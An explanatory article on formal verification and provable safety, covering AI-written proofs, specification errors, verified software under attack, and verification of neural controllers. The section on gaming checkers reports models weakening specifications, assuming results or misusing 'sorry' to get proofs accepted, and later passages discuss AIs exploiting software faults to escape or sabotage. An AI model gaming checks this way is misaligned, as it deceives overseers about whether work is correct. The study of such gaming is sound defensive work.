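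Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers, finished the proof task. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could submit each proof up to 40 times, but 71 per cent passed the first official check and none needed more than seven.

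Repeated attempts in Lean are not comparable with a single attempt in Verus, so the team also gave Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts at the original Verus task on each of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. The model's training data may have included the published Verus proofs, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to memorize.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
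|---|---|---|
| Add proof hints to 782 Dafny programs | 68% (best model, June 2024) | 89% (best model, 2025) |
| Write program and proof for 423 Lean specifications | 22.5% (GPT-5, 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-5.4, up to 50 calls, May 2026) |
| Prove about 1,000 Rust programs correct | 13.8% (GPT-5.5, one attempt, May 2026) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5, repeated attempts, October 2026) |
| Write programs and proofs for 43 whole projects | None | 63% (GPT-5.5, August 2026) |

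The last row comes from Ye and colleagues, whose tasks are closer to real software. An agent has 90 minutes to write all the functions of a project with several modules and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, and ten projects were not completed by any agent. The remaining proofs tended to need facts that hold across the whole project, which the agents had failed to discover and reuse. In a few cases an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. The study did not include Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models, so its scores probably understate what AI can do now.

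### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics shows how far proof search can go when the specification is not in doubt. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but translating the proof into a form a computer can check was a separate task that people expected to take years.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August, and the finished proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

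The agents could work in parallel because Lean checks each theorem separately. They shared a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the software that coordinated the agents. An agent could prove one statement while others worked elsewhere in the tree. Once Lean had accepted a theorem, any agent could safely build on it.

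According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work by hand said the result reveals nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. For provable safety, the most important feature of the result may be how short its specification is. Readers who trust Lean need to check only that the one-line theorem at the end means what Fermat meant. Few programs and no power grids have a specification that short or that widely agreed on.

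### How hard is a checker to game?

A proof checker is harder to fool than a human judge or a set of tests because it rejects invalid steps, even plausible ones. A human judge may be impressed by a plausible answer, and an AI can pass a set of tests while being wrong in all other cases. This makes a proof checker attractive as a source of rewards for training, but a model trained to get proofs accepted can still cheat.

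An AI can get past a proof checker by weakening the specification, for example from "the output is sorted and has the same elements" to "true". It can also keep the specification but assume the result instead of proving it. In Dafny, an AI can insert an instruction to assume something false, and the verifier then accepts whatever comes next, because anything follows from a contradiction. A model can misuse "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, in a similar way.

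Models do try such tricks, and Bursuc and colleagues had to block several. They also prepared for a subtler one, in which the AI opens a comment in one hole and closes it in another so that the checker skips the specification in between, but no model used it. In Ye and colleagues' test, graders rejected GPT-5.5's attempts for cheating on 14 per cent of the specifications it failed to prove.

Because both kinds of cheating leave traces in the file, ordinary software can catch most of them. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the theorem was identical to the original, byte for byte, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Ma and colleagues built similar checks into the rewards for training a model:

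| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The detail in a verifier's error messages matters as well as their speed. The messages show which proof obligations failed, of what kind, and where, so a model can earn partial credit during training for an incomplete proof. With this reward, the share of tasks in which the model wrote both a correct program and its proof rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on Dafny programs held back from training. With a reward that depended only on whether the whole proof passed, the share reached 71.0 per cent.

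The checker can also be wrong. Developers of established proof tools have found and fixed bugs that made the tools accept false proofs, and an AI that searches hard enough for accepted proofs might find another. None of these benchmark studies reports that happening. A small kernel lowers the risk, and running a second, independently written checker on the same Lean proof lowers it further. Researchers can't do this with Verus, because it relies on a solver's result that nobody can check again outside Verus.

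Researchers also have to trust the steps around the checker. If Serbanuta and colleagues had mistranslated a Rust program into Lean, the AI could have written a valid proof about the wrong program. They guarded against this by running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and found no disagreement with the originals. These tests are good evidence that the translations are correct, but they don't prove it.

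### Does the specification match what people meant?

These safeguards protect a specification from tampering, but they don't help if it was wrong to begin with. Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri considers this the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4]. The user might want [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice. An AI could specify and prove either version, and only the user knows which one is right.

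Researchers can still find many bad specifications without asking the user each time. They take inputs with known right answers, alter the answers, and check whether the specification rejects the altered ones. Lahiri describes how this exposed a flaw in a specification for finding the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the output to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output always satisfies it, as in the sorting example.

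Similarly, experts had reviewed the specifications for Xie and colleagues' thousand programming problems, but tests with deliberately wrong outputs then exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The specification allowed the answer [−9,−8].

AI-written specifications are less reliable. In the same study, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.5 per cent of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2 per cent. It got the specification, program and proof all correct for 6.8 per cent. Serbanuta and colleagues have since removed the proof bottleneck, but they started from the benchmark's specifications, so their result doesn't show that newer models write better specifications.

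In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 attempts by five models to write a specification and a proof for Rust programs. Only 42.3 per cent of the attempts that Verus accepted passed three further checks without a warning. One check looked for specifications that are trivially true or exclude every input, another tested each specification on right and wrong outputs, and the third tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. One accepted specification, for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection, required the output to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For the lists [1,2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9].

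The 42.3 per cent is probably too pessimistic, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. The reference specifications could also be wrong. The team flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. When the researchers corrected one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

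A success rate can even hide the absence of a specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that used Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one set of exercises, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs did not specify what the output should be. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that they would return the right answer. The researchers blame the way people report such results more than the system, which followed its original instructions. Their own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

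An AI that writes the specification after seeing the program may copy the program's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models a written requirement together with code that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, some of the specifications were too weak or followed the code instead of the requirement, and better prompts did not fully solve the problem. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

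Researchers could test the specifications in all these studies only because they used programming tasks for which people could say what the right output was. Someone who specifies "no serious harm" for a physical system has far fewer agreed examples to test against, and some of the most informative ones would be accidents.

Lahiri's answer is to ask the user well-chosen questions. His TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. This feedback comes only as fast as people can answer, but it can reveal a mistake that a proof checker would accept in seconds.

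## Do verified programs hold up when they are attacked and used?

A proof checker works in minutes, but it takes longer to learn whether the specification left something out or the proof assumed something false. People find out by attacking the finished program or using it until something goes wrong. Engineers built verified software long before AI could write proofs, so this kind of evidence goes back more than fifteen years.

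### An attack on a helicopter

The most realistic of these tests was DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which examined whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote hackers. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), for each pair of vehicles, engineers developed their tools on an open design, and specialists then applied the tools to a proprietary one. The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The ground vehicles were a research robot and a self-driving heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

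The programme began by testing how secure the vehicles already were. A "red team" of professional penetration testers had six weeks of unrestricted access to them, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

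Engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. After 16 months it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and they had proved three properties of the whole system:

- **Memory safety.** The software never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- **Authentication.** The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or comes from a sender without the right credentials.
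- **Responsiveness.** Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, but failed to break in. Jamming the radio could still stop messages from arriving, and the rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. The rebuilt quadcopter also had only about 80 per cent of the original's satellite navigation features.

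The test in the second phase was harder. Designers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle, so the team left some unverified code on board. They divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions using seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program may use. One partition held the security-critical code, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The red team received full administrator rights over the Linux system.

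After six weeks the red team had not broken in from outside or got out of the Linux partition. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

This is unusually good evidence that verified software can contain a hostile program, because the attackers started inside the machine with complete knowledge of how it worked. The partitions were also proved unable to interfere with each other, so a more capable attacker would have to find a false assumption instead of a bug in the kernel. The assumption that the hardware works correctly is an obvious candidate, and the red team was not allowed to test it. Without the non-interference proof, six weeks of failure by one human team would be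 weak evidence about a more capable attacker.

### What verification cost before AI

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the seL4 kernel, put the 2009 version at 8,700 lines of C, of which it had verified 7,500. The start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code remained unverified. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Fisher and colleagues later put the kernel at about 10,000 lines and the proof at about 480,000. Trustworthy Systems estimated that it spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine on research and better proof tools.

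Programmers often quote a simpler figure. According to the programming blog ImperialViolet (2026), the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. That fits these estimates only if work on tools counts as proving; otherwise the ratio is between five and six to one.

| Verified system | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13, plus 9 on tools |
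| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 with proof | (included) | 3 |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 with proof | (included) | Under 5 |
| certiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |

CompCert is also good enough for commercial use, yet it took less than a quarter as long as seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and its specification is short: the translation must behave as the original does. Nobody can describe the correct behaviour of a microkernel so briefly. Second, a compiler works in separate stages, so its developer can prove one stage at a time, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

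Verified software was also usually somewhat slower. seL4 needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at a common optimisation setting. Developers often speed up a program by adding shortcuts for frequent cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof.

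Fisher and colleagues concluded from these costs that teams should write a program and its proof together, because proving things about existing code is harder, and should verify only the parts that the security of the rest depends on.

### Where testers found the faults

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one without warning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for such faults with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Since every program had only one correct output, any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong.

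Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC mistranslated a comparison between 1 and 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as the larger number.

Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong code because of mistakes in the front end, the first stage of translation, which nobody had verified. Two others came from the formal description of the target chip. The description left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction because the developers expected a later tool to catch any number that was too big. The tool did catch the oversized numbers, but the proof had depended on something outside CompCert.

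CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the development version of early 2011 and found no wrong translations. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found none. They had found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which were covered by proofs, although they had found many in the same stages of other compilers.

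Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did a similar search on software that runs on several servers at once. Such software is notoriously hard to write, because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any server may crash at any moment. The team spent more than eight months on three verified systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

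- **Interface code: 11 bugs.** A thin layer of unverified code connects each system to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network always returns a complete request, so a partial request could crash the server. Another bug allowed a client to hide a second command inside the name of the item it was asking for. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but used a transmission method that can lose or repeat messages.
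- **Verification tools: 3 bugs.** Two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- **Specifications: 2 bugs.** IronFleet's specification, for example, did not guarantee that the servers would carry out each request exactly once.

The researchers looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

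Fonseca and colleagues caution that they studied only three systems, all research prototypes, but their findings closely match those of the compiler study. In both, the proofs removed the kind of bug they were meant to, and the remaining bugs lay in the assumptions and the unverified parts. This pattern also made the feedback useful. The interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so the team could build a testing toolkit that focused on it and automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

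### Two correct proofs and a broken network

Sometimes a system fails even though every component has a proof. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that secured most Wi-Fi networks.

A device joins such a network through a four-message "handshake", in which it and the router work out a shared encryption key. They then encrypt each piece of data with this key and a nonce, a number they must never use twice with the same key. Researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved both the secrecy of the key and the security of the encryption method, and that for more than a decade nobody had found an attack better than guessing passwords.

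The attacker sits between the device and the router and relays their messages. The basic attack works like this:

1. The attacker lets the first three messages through. The device installs the key, sets the nonce to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the router concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The attacker passes on the repeated message, and the device installs the same key a second time.
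4. Installing the key resets the nonce to 0, so the device encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

The repeated nonces let the attacker decrypt traffic and, with some of the encryption methods that WPA2 allows, forge it.

The attack contradicted neither proof. The handshake result still holds because the attacker never learns the key. The encryption result assumes that nonces do not repeat, but in the attack they did. That assumption would have held if each device had installed each key only once, but the handshake proof did not cover key installation.

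Repairing it was also difficult. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) reports that Vanhoef and Piessens, who discovered the flaw, proposed a fix, that the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and that by 2018 the two researchers had found ways round both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It included features that seem to have little to do with security, such as the sleep mode that saves a device's battery. They used the model to prove that some of the later fixes are sufficient.

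Fifteen years passed between the first proofs and one that covered this attack. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and nobody had modelled enough of it to see how the parts interact. The newer proof covers only the protocol's design, so the software in a particular router could still implement it incorrectly.

### Software that AI wrote and proved

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert the widely used compression library zlib into verified Lean code. Lean's chief architect describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved the library's main properties. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and needed little human guidance.

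The work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference that featured the project. The main theorem, in simplified notation, is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB

AI Engineer notes that a plain-language version of this requirement would not include the size limit. The AI added the limit to make the proof easier, and de Moura expects a human engineer would remove it.

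The theorem has two larger gaps. A program that leaves its data unchanged would also satisfy it, so tests still had to show that the library compresses data. The theorem also covers only data that the library has compressed, but an attacker would send a file made to cause trouble.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes experimented with such files, using another Claude agent and fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find any that cause a fault. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then tested the library 105.8 million times in about 19 hours.

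The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the runtime, the unverified C++ code on which every Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If a file falsely gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then copies the file into a much too small space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean at the time.

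The other fault was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems cover. If the data size recorded in a small file is several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first.

kirancodes concludes that verification works where people apply it, which is also what the compiler study found. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, though. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without a theorem about it, and the attacking agent itself gave the credit to Lean's type system. A search for files that the library decompresses wrongly would have been a better test of the proofs.

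Ordinary zlib still contained faults in mid-2026, despite decades of use. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) that an OpenAI model set up tests for about a dozen of the library's entry points and found bugs that the standard tests did not reach. The two experiments used different methods, so they don't show how much safer the Lean version is, but they show that AI has shortened the slow feedback loop as well as the fast one. The HACMS engineers waited 16 months for the first attack on a rebuilt vehicle, which took six weeks. Claude built the Lean library in about a week, and another agent attacked it over a weekend.

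Even the program that checks the proofs needs this kind of testing. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that made Lean display a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next one.

Large companies are also adopting verified components. Amazon uses SampCert, which generates the random noise that hides individuals' data in published statistics. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and produces one type of noise more than twice as fast as a common alternative. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying the code its engineers write, without requiring them to use a special simplified style. Microsoft Research's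 *How Rust, Lean, Aeneas, and AI agents are helping scale formal verification* announces the first verified parts, including an implementation of an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers.

The most ambitious project is Signal Shot, which aims to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust code. The Signal messaging service protects the messages of more than 100 million people. Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation announced the project in April 2026, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls it a challenge to the community, so it is still a goal rather than a result. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show the foundation's tools for mapping dependencies between parts of the code and tracking the proofs of each part.

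Part of this work had begun earlier. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company analysed one of Signal's new protocols and helped improve it. For the next protocol, Cryspen and Signal worked together from the first design to the finished code, as Fisher and colleagues had recommended.

Verified cryptography has also had faults. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises a review by a researcher named Kobeissi of cryptographic libraries used by Signal and by projects at Google. Kobeissi found 13 problems that verification had missed. Nine were in code outside the verified part, but four were in the specifications and proofs.

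Repeating a proof with different tools can expose such mistakes. De Moura gives the example of Rabia, a protocol that lets servers agree on a shared result. When researchers verified it again in Lean, they found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two tools had missed.

### Is secure software AI safety work?

Advocates of provable safety hope that verified software will limit the damage an AI can do. An AI that wanted to copy itself, steal money or seize equipment would often have to exploit a software fault, as would a criminal using an AI. If the program has no such fault, greater intelligence doesn't help the attacker. This defence also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's goals or detect its intentions. In HACMS, the kernel contained a hostile red team that had administrator rights.

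de Moura adds that people will need protection from the AI systems that write their software. Someone who tampered with a model's training data could cause it to insert subtle vulnerabilities into everything it writes. Human reviewers might miss them, but a formal specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model. De Moura would like to see the most widely used software rebuilt with proofs, starting with cryptography and common libraries, and made freely available so that everyone can inspect and reuse it.

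A proof protects only the properties that the specification covers. Suppose an AI rewrites an encryption library so that it returns the right answers but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An eavesdropper could learn about the key by timing the program. De Moura uses this example to argue for proofs, since requiring a proof about timing would expose the flaw. But the sabotaged library would still pass if the proof covered only its answers.

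Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, says that better software security is not in itself an AI safety agenda. One reason to agree with him is that companies have commercial reasons to do much of this work. Amazon and Microsoft already pay for verified components, and faults in their products would cost them money even if nobody worried about rogue AI. Safety funders probably add more when they pay for software that many people depend on but nobody owns, or for independent attacks on it, as ARIA plans to do.

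An AI may also do harm without breaking into anything. People give AI agents passwords, payment details and control of machines so that the agents can do useful work. The HACMS engineers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every properly authenticated message. If an AI with valid credentials sent a harmful command, the verified software would therefore carry it out, and more dependably than the original software.

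Hatfield-Dodds is right that secure software is not enough, but the systems that provable-safety researchers propose still need it. A gatekeeper is itself a program, and an AI could exploit a bug in it to avoid having to prove anything. The seL4 experiment is evidence that engineers can build a partition strong enough to protect such a program.

In the last phase of HACMS, the engineers went beyond keeping intruders out and added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands when a vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed in its zone despite malicious software, whether a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera. Because the geofence limits the helicopter no matter who gives the orders, it would also restrain an AI with valid credentials. But a proof about the geofence's code can't guarantee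 that the sensors report the helicopter's true position, or that the helicopter can turn in time in a strong wind.

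## How can an AI that controls a physical process be given a guarantee?

The geofence on the HACMS helicopter has to take over before the helicopter reaches the edge of its permitted area, because a moving aircraft cannot turn on the spot. In most physical processes, by the time harm is one step away, it may likewise be too late to prevent it, so a guarantee has to cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

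To guarantee safety, engineers can prove that a learned controller is safe in every state it could encounter. Alternatively, they can leave the AI unverified and check each action before it takes effect, with a backup controller ready to take over.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate is a function h that gives every state of the system a number, chosen so that the number never drops below zero during operation. It has to meet three conditions:

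- **Start.** h(x) ≥ 0 for every state x in which the system may start.
- **Separation.** h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- **Step.** If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0 for every next state x′ that the world model allows under this controller.

The proof works like a loop invariant in software. It assigns a number to each state of the system. The number starts at zero or above, no step takes it below zero, and every unsafe state has a number below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

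Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and must not hit a wall. Its distance d from the wall is not a good barrier, because a fast car can be far away and still unable to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance at speed v gives a better one:

h = d − v²/10

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the wall, h is 10 and the controller doesn't have to brake fully yet. At 30 metres, h is −10, so the car is certain to crash. A controller meets the step condition if it is braking fully by the time h falls to zero.

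A control barrier function, h, isn't tied to one controller. It requires only that whenever h is at least zero, some available action keeps it there. Software can then replace a dangerous proposed action with the nearest one that keeps h at or above zero. Researchers introduced these functions for adaptive cruise control and have since applied them to drones and two-legged robots, according to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026).

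A Lyapunov function V proves something else, that the system settles at a target state x\*, such as a drone hovering in place. Within some bounded region around the target, it must satisfy:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x;
- V(x′) < V(x) for every state x other than x\*.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that engineers usually build these functions by hand to resemble energy. A swinging pendulum, for example, loses energy to friction until it hangs still. If a controller halves a drone's height error at every step, V can be the square of the error, which falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

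Designers who want a drone to return to its hovering point and never hit a wall need to prove both properties. A drone that is guaranteed to return may still hit a wall on the way, and one that never hits a wall may drift forever.

### How a neural network can propose the proof

Finding h or V by hand gets hard when a system has more than a few variables. A neural network can propose one instead:

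1. Engineers train a network to represent the function, often together with the controller, and penalise it for breaking the conditions on a sample of states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region, not just the sample, for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the engineers add it to the training data and train again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

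*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes several versions of this loop. A badly trained network fails the check. But the loop may never finish, and failure doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because a better certificate might exist.

The verifier's task is harder than Lean's because it has to cover a continuous range of states. It typically calculates an interval that must contain the network's output, and cuts the range into smaller pieces if the interval is too wide. In the earlier example of x − x, handling each half of the range separately narrows the interval from between −1 and 1 to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further cuts narrow it more.

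The number of pieces can grow very quickly as the number of variables increases. Cutting each variable into ten slices gives 100 pieces for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Good verifiers cut only where necessary, but the number of pieces can still grow quickly. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) sped up the search with graphics chips and tested it on six simulated systems, but says that verification is still expected to become intractable for systems with very many variables.

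One way to verify a large system is to prove it safe in parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each agent its own Lyapunov function and limits how strongly neighbours can affect one another, so the verifier never has to search the states of the whole group at once.

### From collision advice to collision avoidance

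The classic test of neural-network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original was a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, which researchers compressed into neural networks, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). The 45 networks each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each network uses five measurements to select either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

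Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A verifier that tried both cases for every neuron would have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 standard questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

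These properties concern only the network's advice. As Mehmood and colleagues point out, proving them does not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Proving that they will requires verifying the whole loop, in which the network's output moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the network's next input.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on twelve mathematical models of such loops. The tools calculate a reachable set, which is certain to contain every state the system could get into during a fixed period. The results below are for one tool, CORA.

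| Task | State variables | Neurons in the network | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car in front brakes | 6 | 100 | 5 seconds | Proved | 3 seconds |
| Drone climbs to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 seconds | Proved | 33 seconds |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 seconds | Proved | 412 seconds |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | 4 | 128 | 6 seconds | Proved | 2 seconds |
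| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 512 | 40 seconds | Undecided | 95 seconds |

The two robot controllers are the same size, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of possible states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points. In the spacecraft task, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the reachable set kept growing until it was useless. A cautious calculation can therefore fail to verify a controller that may be safe. The proofs also cover only a few seconds of operation, whereas a barrier certificate would have no time limit.

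One of the twelve loops is related to ACAS Xu and tells a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts out descending at one of four speeds, about 130 feet above another aircraft, and must stay at least 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. For a pilot who always responds in the worst permitted way, CORA proved the slowest descent safe and found violations for the other three, taking about a tenth of a second or less to compute each result.

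A violation can occur even when the network gives the best possible advice. In the fastest case the aircraft is descending at 28.5 feet per second, and the model allows a pull-up of at most a third of gravity. Stopping the descent takes about 38 feet, which leaves a gap of at most 95 feet, so no advice could have met the specification. Like the car 30 metres from the wall, the aircraft started on the wrong side of any valid barrier.

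### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on problems of very different sizes. These are some of their results:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
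| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% |

"Solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a valid counterexample. The safety certificates must satisfy the separation and step conditions across a whole bounded state space. The tool proved that six of them do and found counterexamples for six.

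The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tools did well on the image generators, some with 68 million parameters, because only five inputs could vary. For the photographs, they had to show that tiny changes to the pixels could not change the network's answer. The organisers had removed the easiest cases from those two tests, so the percentages understate what the tools can do on such networks.

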